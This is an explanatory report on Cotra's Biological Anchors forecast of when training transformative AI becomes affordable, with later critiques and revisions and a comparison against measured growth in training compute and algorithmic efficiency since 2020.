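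The tenfold increase allows for the inefficiency of 2020's designs. The brain's computing power doesn't change, so without this adjustment a forecaster would have got the same answer in 1980 as in 2020, which would imply that forty years of work on algorithms had saved no computation.

The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement. Christiano had found that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Comparing AI with animals suggests a smaller gap. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, ran on about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra found it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. She also guessed that a useful machine would need about a tenth as much computation because it could do without many of the skills that people needed in their ancestral environment. She settled on ten times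 the estimate for the brain and added a lot of uncertainty.

The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, because larger models need more training data. In typical networks, each parameter takes 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra expects that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second is enough for a machine to work at human speed. A synapse receives a spike about that often, people read about four words per second, and skilled video-game players react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses about 30, which gives a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses by her count.

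Researchers can change this ratio. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, use only some of their parameters for each input. She expected researchers to do the opposite if they could, and use fewer parameters for the same computation, since that would reduce the data they need.

### From parameters to training compute

Cotra's formula for the neural-network hypotheses has three factors:

**Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)**

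*F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second and *P* is its number of parameters. The expression in brackets is a scaling law for the number of data points the model needs, with *K* at about 1,700 and the exponent α at about 0.8. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each data point lasts. With the median short horizon of 32 seconds, her central values give:

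- 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters
- 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points
- 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points × 32 seconds ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds of experience
- 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

That much experience comes to about 660 million years, roughly as long as animals have had neurons.

The result is about 20 times Cotra's stated median of 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons. She multiplied probability distributions rather than single values, which presumably explains most of the gap. Rounding also contributes. *Biological Anchors* simplifies her result to 10³⁰ FLOP times the horizon in seconds, which gives 3 × 10³¹ for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones and 3 × 10³⁷ for long ones. Cotra has 10³¹ and 10³⁸ for the short and long cases, while Epoch AI has 10³² and 10³⁷, so they seem to have rounded in opposite directions in each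 case. The discrepancy hardly matters given how uncertain the inputs are.

The estimate of the brain's computing power affects the estimate of training compute in two ways. A model that runs on ten times as many FLOP/s takes ten times as much computation for each second of training. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs about 6.3 times as much data. Together these raise its training compute about 63-fold, so if the estimate of the brain's computing power is off by one order of magnitude, the estimate of training compute is off by nearly two.

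The exponent of 0.8 was a compromise between theoretical results, which suggested 1 (data growing in proportion to parameters), and experiments, which gave anything from about 0.4 to 1.4. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that the best way to use more training compute was to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. This is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after one of their models, and corresponds to an exponent of 1, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that some bounds in statistical learning theory also support equal proportions.

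For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, Cotra's scaling law gives about two data points per parameter. If each token counts as one data point, the newer law requires about nine times as many, which raises the worked example to about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. But Chinchilla did better than a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Developers may therefore not need such a large model, and a smaller one would take less computation to train. The higher exponent increases the computation needed to train a model of a given size, so it's a reason to raise the estimate only for someone who is sure of the size.

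### How long until the feedback arrives?

The effective horizon length is how much data, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *Biological Anchors* contrasts playing a slot machine, where the player knows the result after one second, with starting a company, where finding out might take ten years. If a model needed as many ten-year attempts to learn business as one-second attempts to learn slot machines, training it for business would take 300 million times as much computation.

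Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and found everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Her short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 seconds, her medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so it varies by nine orders of magnitude from the shortest horizon to the longest. It varies by about seven orders of magnitude across Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's computing power, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

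Cotra's case for long horizons starts with how slowly machines learn compared with people. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years of reading, and was still much less useful than a person for almost any job involving language. Cotra thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would face problems that its training data did not fully cover. She doubted that researchers could design such an efficient learning method by hand. Gradient descent, the usual method, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use.

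She therefore expected developers to rely on meta-learning, in which a slow training process produces a model with its own, faster way of learning. Evolution seems to have produced animals' ability to learn this way, over many generations that each lasted months or years. If it takes a lifetime to find out whether a change in the brain makes an animal a better learner, the equivalent test for a model might take just as long.

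She gives the example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She assumes that one attempt takes an hour, and that the model needs at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts it somewhere between a bee and a mouse. Training it would take:

**3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ FLOP per second × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

At 2020 prices, that would have cost about $200 million. Nobody would have paid that much, so the fact that nobody had built such a model by then was only weak evidence against meta-learning.

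Cotra also lists several ways developers could avoid long horizons. People can judge an action before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A developer can train a model on short steps of reasoning, let it chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's Go programs learned in a similar way. Some skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones, as arithmetic does from small numbers to large.

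Long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagines a game in which the player controls a complicated body and wins by walking left for 10,000 steps. Most of the training goes into learning to walk, which is difficult, but the player finds out almost immediately whether each movement worked. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt but needs few attempts, because there is very little to learn. The average horizon could therefore be much closer to 1 than to 10,000. Similarly, matches in the game Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program reached a high standard with a horizon of about 2 minutes, mainly because it was so good at fast combat.

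Most useful work combines skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on how much long-term practice the model needs. If even 1% of the data must come from tasks that last a year, the average is at least three and a half days. In another of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks that last 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody had measured this share, or shown that training data divides up this way.

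The idea could be tested on language models. Most of their training is next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon, but developers then train them on people's ratings of whole answers, where feedback takes longer to arrive. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes estimating the computation for each phase separately, with its own horizon. If the model learns most of what it needs in the first phase, the average horizon stays short even when the final task is long. Several researchers had already told Cotra they found it plausible that learning to predict what comes next would take up most of the computation.

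The long range may also be too pessimistic for science. One early reader of her draft pointed out that even if a scientist works 40 hours a week for a year to produce one data point, that is only 2,000 hours, or about 7 million seconds, which is near the bottom of the long range. Cotra thought medium horizons the most likely. She gave short horizons 20%, medium ones 30% and long ones 15%. (Epoch AI's summary has the short and long weights the other way round.)

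### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs

**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

in that time. This was only about ten times the training compute of AlphaStar. If machines learned as efficiently as children, somebody could have trained a transformative model in 2020 for about $10 million.

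Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she calls "somewhat arbitrary". Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. GPT-3's training data came to about 100 lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics that a machine would have to learn.

Christiano's comparison with nature supports this. Human inventions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts, but use only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy while working. Cotra thought brain FLOP/s is more like the energy a finished product uses, while a lifetime's computation is more like the cost of making it. The comparison is loose, but it explains why she raised the lifetime anchor by a factor of 1,000 and brain FLOP/s by a factor of only 10.

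That gives 10²⁷ FLOP. The last increase, to 10²⁸, comes from an argument about markets. If anyone could have built transformative AI for the price of AlphaStar, about $1 million, some company would presumably have done it already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, especially at the low end. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

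She saw two ways the lifetime anchor could still be right. A model far smaller than the brain might be enough, if it could learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. Or researchers might find a way to train a large model on far less data than existing trends suggest. She thought both unlikely and gave the anchor a weight of 5%. Someone who expects engineers to copy the brain's way of learning would give it much more weight.

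### The genome anchor

The human genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build. Each of its roughly 3 billion pairs of bases holds two bits, so the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. Evolution searched among these compact instructions, and not among all possible arrangements of 10¹⁴ or more synapses. Under the genome anchor, researchers could do the same. The model still runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but it has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters. Training has to improve them over horizons as long as a generation, about five years on average. Cotra's median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. (As with short horizons, multiplying the central values gives a higher figure, about 3 × 10³⁴.)

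Taken literally, this requires a very strange network, in which each parameter takes part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, compared with about 30 in the neural-network anchors. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network quickly, and it wasn't clear that current training methods would work on it. She found another interpretation more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary network and the genome would indicate only how much the network has to learn from slow feedback.

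There was some evidence against even the genome anchor. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so if the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model could learn to pick up new video games from about 7.5 × 10⁸ attempts. At an hour per attempt and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, that takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost a few million dollars in 2020 instead of $200 million. None of the various researchers who had tried meta-learning had produced anything like this. Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

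The lifetime and genome anchors use the estimate of brain FLOP/s only once, unlike the neural-network anchors. If the brain performs ten times as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith estimates, the starting figure for each of these two anchors rises tenfold rather than 63-fold.

### The evolution anchor

The hypothesis that implies the most computation is that training will take as much as evolution did. Cotra estimated that amount by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the total rate of computation in all animals' nervous systems at a typical moment.

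Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals since then have been tiny. There are about 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes (small worms such as *C. elegans*) alive today, and Cotra allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each, since *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. The world's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform slightly less computation in total than the worms. People have also existed in large numbers only very recently, so she treated the average ancestor as a nematode:

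**10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

This estimate depends on how many worms there were and how much computation a worm's nervous system performs, not on the human brain. Cotra says she had not investigated either worm figure very thoroughly.

She expected engineers to improve on evolution. Nothing kept animal populations to the smallest size that would produce intelligence, and survival depends partly on luck, which makes it a noisy test of an animal's abilities. But she left the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

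*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes a different method, which the forecaster Ege Erdil used to get 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules per year. That is enough for about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year at the Landauer limit and the temperature of space. He then reduced the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth is much warmer than space, each FLOP erases many bits, real systems work far above the limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. That left 10³⁶ FLOP per year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

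Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of real bodies and brains, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They meant these as upper limits, so it is a little surprising that both are below Cotra's median. The agreement may be partly luck, given how rough both methods are.

### Is evolution an upper bound?

The evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight, but some readers rely on it as an upper limit on the computation needed. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so it seems that engineers with the same amount of computation should be able to do so too. Someone could accept this argument while doubting the other five anchors. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the whole method as a way of setting limits, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Sempere (2022), in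 *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, found the argument from evolution particularly forceful but explained why the estimate might be too low.

Sempere objected that neurons need something to react to. To train AlphaGo, DeepMind had to simulate the Go board as well as the player. Similarly, anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, but Cotra's calculation covers only their nervous systems. He didn't know how detailed this world would have to be. The game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a faithful copy of the Earth might need far more than any supercomputer can supply.

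Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation a simulated environment would add. Running Minecraft's recommended hardware for a billion years would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an existing simulation of the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10²⁹. Both figures are tiny compared with 10⁴¹, but one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ animals, and a model of the atmosphere contains no food or predators.

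One reply to Sempere used a better comparison. Simulating the neurons in Cotra's estimate takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would make little difference. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10¹² FLOP/s for each ten-metre square, as much as a high-end graphics card provides, which might well be enough for detailed physics. Giving every worm its own simulated environment at 10¹¹ FLOP/s, however, would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

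Cotra thinks simulating the environment will probably take less computation than running the model. The environment takes almost no computation for text, images and code, and took about as much as the model for video games. Her view is reasonable for the neural-network anchors, where developers choose the training tasks, but harder to justify for a rerun of evolution, where no one knows which features of the world mattered. According to another reply to Sempere, the computation needed for simulations may not fall as quickly as that needed for machine-learning algorithms, so the evolution anchor could also fall more slowly than Cotra assumed.

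The most extreme version that Ahuja and Schmidt discuss comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in 10 billion people, multiplied by a million to include everything else, and got 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Even that is probably too low for a simulation of individual molecules. But this is an estimate for copying the history of life, whereas Cotra wants to know how much computation it would take to produce an intelligent machine by a method no better than evolution. Engineers who had 10⁴¹ FLOP would not use it to simulate the molecules in people's bodies.

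Jennifer Lin raised another problem in *Biological anchors external review*. Even with enough computation, engineers would need a set of possible designs that includes an intelligent one and that they can search efficiently. Lin points out that nobody knows how to specify such a set. Evolution could alter the brain's wiring, how its cells behave and how it develops, whereas a 2020 training run changed only the parameters of a fixed network design. This seems a stronger objection than the computation needed to simulate an environment, because more computation doesn't solve it.

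There is also a problem with treating evolution's success as evidence, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10²⁰, every species that asked how intelligence evolved would find that it had evolved on their own planet. People would therefore observe the same history whether the evolution of intelligence was likely or a fluke. If it was a fluke, a second run with the same computation would almost certainly fail.

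Engineers could make up for a success rate of one in 10²⁰ with far less than 10²⁰ times as much computation. In a common model, evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. With six such steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the sixth power of the time, so a run 2,000 times as long would be about 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil used Robin Hanson's hard-steps model and concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at up to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

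The correction could also be zero. In Hanson's model, the hard steps are spread fairly evenly through the history of life, so the last one should have happened about 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years. If so, the step from apes to people was probably not a hard one, and the hard steps came earlier. The correction is then zero only if engineers can start after those steps, which they probably can because they already have working networks that learn.

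These objections make evolution an unreliable upper bound, especially for anyone who treats 10⁴¹ FLOP as surely enough. They change the overall forecast much less. Sempere suggested that most readers should change their views by 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much they had relied on this anchor. Others thought the anchor deserved less weight to begin with. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn, a critic who expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, cut its weight to 3% because evolution searches so inefficiently.

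### How Cotra set the weights

Cotra started with the largest estimate, giving a 90% probability that evolution's computation, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020's methods. She then gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor's computation, or less, would be enough, which leaves 10% for the evolution anchor.

She considered long horizons the "naive default" because they follow if the model is roughly brain-sized, data requirements grow as they had in the past, and no one finds a shortcut to long-term skills. Her 80% reflects her view that nothing fundamental would stop existing training methods from working at that scale, though she could see how someone might put it as low as a third. Of the 80%, she gave 35% to lifetime, short horizons and the genome together and 30% to medium horizons, which left 15% for long horizons.

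The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not have been enough. Training might get stuck on poor solutions however long it runs, or the brain might be far more powerful than Carlsmith thinks. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible, but she didn't see how anyone could justify 50%. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. 10⁴¹ FLOP was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford, enough to train a model 100 million times the size of any that existed. She doubted that even experts could be confident such a run would fail, since most had never had reason to think about one.

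She had no way to estimate how much more than 10⁴¹ FLOP might be necessary, so in her forecast she assumed that if evolution's computation isn't enough, nobody will develop transformative AI this century.

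## From training compute to a year, and how the 2020 forecast has fared

To turn her anchors into a year, Cotra asked when a developer would first be able to pay for the training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, the answer depends on three trends: algorithms that need less computation, cheaper hardware, and developers' growing willingness to spend.

### When could somebody afford it?

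For each year, the model compares two quantities:

**Affordable FLOP = largest budget × FLOP per dollar**

**Required FLOP = requirement with 2020's algorithms ÷ gain from algorithmic progress since 2020**

The forecast date is the first year in which the affordable amount is at least as large as the required amount.

Cotra assumed that developers would spend more and more on their largest training runs, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. In 2020, 1% of US GDP was about $210 billion, far more than anyone had spent on a training run. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy.

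She expected algorithmic progress to halve the required computation every 2 to 3.5 years, and she capped the total reduction this century.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | About 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | About 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 years | About 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | About 1,000-fold |
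| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | About 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | About 100,000-fold |

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how the parts combine. Suppose the largest economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, and developers always spend the full 1% of its GDP. Suppose also a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, the price Cotra's examples imply, and this price halves every two and a half years.

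- Required in 2040: 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is as low as the limit allows
- Affordable in 2040: $380 billion × 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar ≈ 10³¹ FLOP
- Affordable in 2044: $430 billion × 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar ≈ 3.3 × 10³¹ FLOP

The date is therefore 2044. Cotra's model is more complicated, because it uses a range of possible requirements for each anchor and lets budgets grow over time. When she combined the anchors using her weights, the model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Nearly half of the remaining 22% comes from her assumption that nobody will develop it this century if it needs more computation than evolution used.

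These are the dates when a developer could afford the training run. The AI would arrive somewhat later, because a developer still has to decide to do the run, design it and make it work.

### Earlier dates in 2022 and 2023

Cotra's own view in 2020 was close to the model's. She put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. In 2022 she moved to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She said most of the change came from further thought and conversations rather than events. The revision is therefore a weak test of the model, though it shows how far her judgement could move within two years.

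In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her method in a report for Open Philanthropy. He forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, if one FLOP with 2025's algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020's, it counts as ten.

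The main addition was AI that speeds up AI research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of people's work, including research on algorithms and chips. Both then improve faster, which makes the next AI system more capable and speeds up research further. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He calculated that developers would take about 12 years to get from 20% to all tasks without AI's help, and about 5 years with it.

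Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method. He used the same estimates of required training compute, so the whole difference comes from other parts of the model. Besides faster research, he allowed larger budgets than Cotra did, and he considered whether running AI with an enormous amount of computation could partly make up for less training.

Cotra has since shortened her timeline further. In a later comment, she gave roughly a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, whereas her 2020 model gives about 5% and 9% to 11% by the same years. The comparison is loose because the later forecast was for a weaker milestone than transformative AI, which exaggerates the change. The model also estimates only when transformative AI becomes affordable to train, which understates the change.

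### Growth since 2020

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so researchers can't yet check the forecast's date, only its inputs. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check the inputs to Davidson's model. Scott Alexander applied the results to Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected the effective compute of the largest training runs to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by about 10.7. Physical computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close, which he considers impressive because it meant more or less predicting the construction of today's giant data centres. Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic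 efficiency, which they expected to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude higher. The table shows how long training compute would take to reach that anchor at a constant rate of growth, ignoring limits on budgets and algorithms.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
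|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6 times | 21 | 2041 |
| 10.7 times | 11 | 2031 |

The first row uses the figure that Crox gives for Davidson's original model. Crox compares expected growth of 2.5 times a year with measured growth of about 12 times. The expected 2.5 comes from physical computation growing about 1.9 times a year and algorithms improving about 1.3 times. Physical computation actually grew four to five times a year, so Davidson's model underestimated it by about as much as it underestimated algorithmic progress. Alexander's conclusion that a single input caused most of the error therefore fits Alexander's own figures better than Crox's.

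### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get a date of about 2030 for automating the whole economy. Replacing the original growth rates with Epoch AI's faster ones moves the date from 2040 to late 2034 by itself. Crox also reduced the training compute required, from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³² (both measured with 2022's algorithms). Alexander mentions only the growth rates when reporting the 2030 date.

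Crox based the lower figure on what AI could already do. He judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with a central estimate of 2.5%. Davidson's model implies that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times as much effective compute. Crox estimated the effective compute of existing systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP and scaled up from that figure.

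Changing only the requirement moves the date to 2032. Making both changes moves it to late 2028, and Crox then allowed growth to slow as training runs became more expensive. His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. The 2.5% is a weak basis for a forecast because, as he acknowledged, it is hard to support with data. But because he used it, a good part of the shift to an earlier date comes from observing AI systems at work, and the rest comes from correcting the growth rates.

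The forecast also depends on how far algorithms can improve. Alexander suggests that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's expectations. In the worked example above, however, a threefold improvement each year wouldn't change the date. The requirement would reach its floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2026 instead of 2040, but hardware still wouldn't be cheap enough for developers to afford that much compute until 2044. Without the floor, the same rate of progress gives 2030. To get the earlier date, Cotra would have had to assume both faster progress and a much lower floor.

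If the measured rate is right, the limits were too low. A threefold improvement each year compounds to about 730-fold between 2020 and 2026, which is most of the thousandfold improvement that Cotra allowed the medium-horizon anchor for the whole century. At that rate, improvement would have passed the hundredfold limit for short horizons in 2024.

We also don't know yet whether the original forecast was wrong about the date. Alexander judges it mainly against current expectations, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but those forecasts rely on much of the same evidence about growth, so all of them could be wrong together.

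### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation later image classifiers needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. They trained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each when it reached AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. On average, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

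That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, much slower than the 3 times that Epoch AI measured later. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to how hard the task is, and according to later research, the rate of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the large savings, whereas many more remain to be found at the frontier, where a task is only just possible.

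Cotra then chose an even slower rate than the study had found. She thought that both this study and an earlier survey of six areas of computing probably overestimated progress towards transformative AI. They covered narrow tasks with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work directly on improving. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Researchers might also have to make progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, to halve the computation a transformative model required. She said there was a lot of room for judgement, and that some readers might reasonably adjust the figure in the other direction.

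Cotra's estimate would have been far too low even if she had used the study's figure unchanged. That figure accounts for about 70% of the gap between 1.3 and 3 times a year, measured in orders of magnitude, and her adjustment accounts for the other 30%.

Her reasons for the adjustment may still be good. Epoch AI's figure also comes from tasks with clear scores, mostly predicting text and classifying images. Nobody has measured how fast the computation needed for transformative AI is falling, and it could be falling more slowly than the computation needed to predict text.

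### What critics had noticed

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford even an absurd amount of it. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had been open about how little time she spent on that forecast, but he objected that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

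Alexander disagrees with nostalgebraist about Moore's law, which Alexander thinks turned out not to matter very much. But he agrees that the result depended on one or two inputs, and that many inputs were rough guesses. The example nostalgebraist mentioned only in passing turned out to be more important than his main one.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, although he had two more years of data. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used a range of values for the compute required in 2020, but single values for inputs such as how quickly hardware prices fall and algorithms improve. The output therefore left out most of the uncertainty about those inputs. If Cotra had used ranges for them too, a standard analysis would probably have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.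 The forecast would also have given more probability to dates as early as 2030.

A 2022 forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about several of these trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their answers differed substantially from Cotra's on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Using their answers in her model, while keeping her estimates of the compute required, changed the results substantially.

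### How fast are algorithms improving?

Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year is better than one from a single study of image classifiers, but it is still uncertain because its researchers had few data points, had to combine results from different tests, and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Some critics also think the method confuses reducing the computing power existing models need with making new, larger ones better. Because of these criticisms, Crox used a rate of 1.5 times a year in his most conservative scenario. He also thought progress might have sped up to 10 times a year with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

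A single rate may also misdescribe the improvement in algorithms. Effective compute treats better algorithms as though they multiplied every FLOP by the same amount, whatever the size of the model. But transformers, the design behind today's language models, do better than older designs at large scale and worse at small scale, so a comparison of small models could miss the improvement entirely. On the other hand, researchers often make a model more efficient by tuning settings that help only that model or its close relatives, so the gains may not carry over to the next generation.

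### The anchors compared with real training runs

The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for a model from 2025. That is about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in 32 years, according to Carlsmith's best guess. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range, the training run used about five times as much computation as a brain does in those 32 years.

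So matching a brain's lifetime of computation isn't enough to produce transformative AI with current methods. Cotra had expected this, which is why she multiplied the figure by about 1,000. 10²⁴ FLOP might still be enough if somebody finds a learning method as efficient as the brain's.

The anchors in Cotra's table are based on 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. The table below multiplies 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the gains from five years of algorithmic progress at different rates. These figures were calculated for this report and are not published estimates.

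| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | Effective compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra and Davidson) | 4 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 13 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 times (Epoch AI) | 243 | 10²⁹ |
| 10 times (Crox's fast case) | 100,000 | 5 × 10³¹ |

At Epoch AI's rate, developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP by about a factor of ten, but at either of the slower rates they haven't reached it. They haven't reached 10³² FLOP at any of these rates, so the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors remain untested. The short-horizon anchor of 10³¹ FLOP is about 80 times higher than the largest run at Epoch AI's rate.

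Passing 10²⁸ FLOP counts only somewhat against the lifetime anchor. That figure is the middle of a wide range, so Cotra's estimate gave about an even chance that the lifetime hypothesis would require more. Davidson also allows experts two to five years of experimenting with a new amount of computation before they can use it well, and at Epoch AI's rate developers have had this much for only a short time. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight, so rejecting it completely would hardly change her forecast.

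Her model gave only about an 8% chance that anyone could afford transformative AI by 2030, so its absence in 2026 is what the model predicted. Data on training runs can show that her growth rates were too low, but not yet which anchor is right.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concludes that the "seconds" anchor has already failed, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't transformative. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. When Alexander wrote, the time horizon had reached hours and was approaching a day. By May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for one model.

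This confuses two different quantities. Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training, while the METR time horizon measures what the finished model can do. A student who gets feedback on every sentence might still learn to write a book. Similarly, a model could learn almost everything from feedback that arrives within seconds and then complete a task that takes a person two days.

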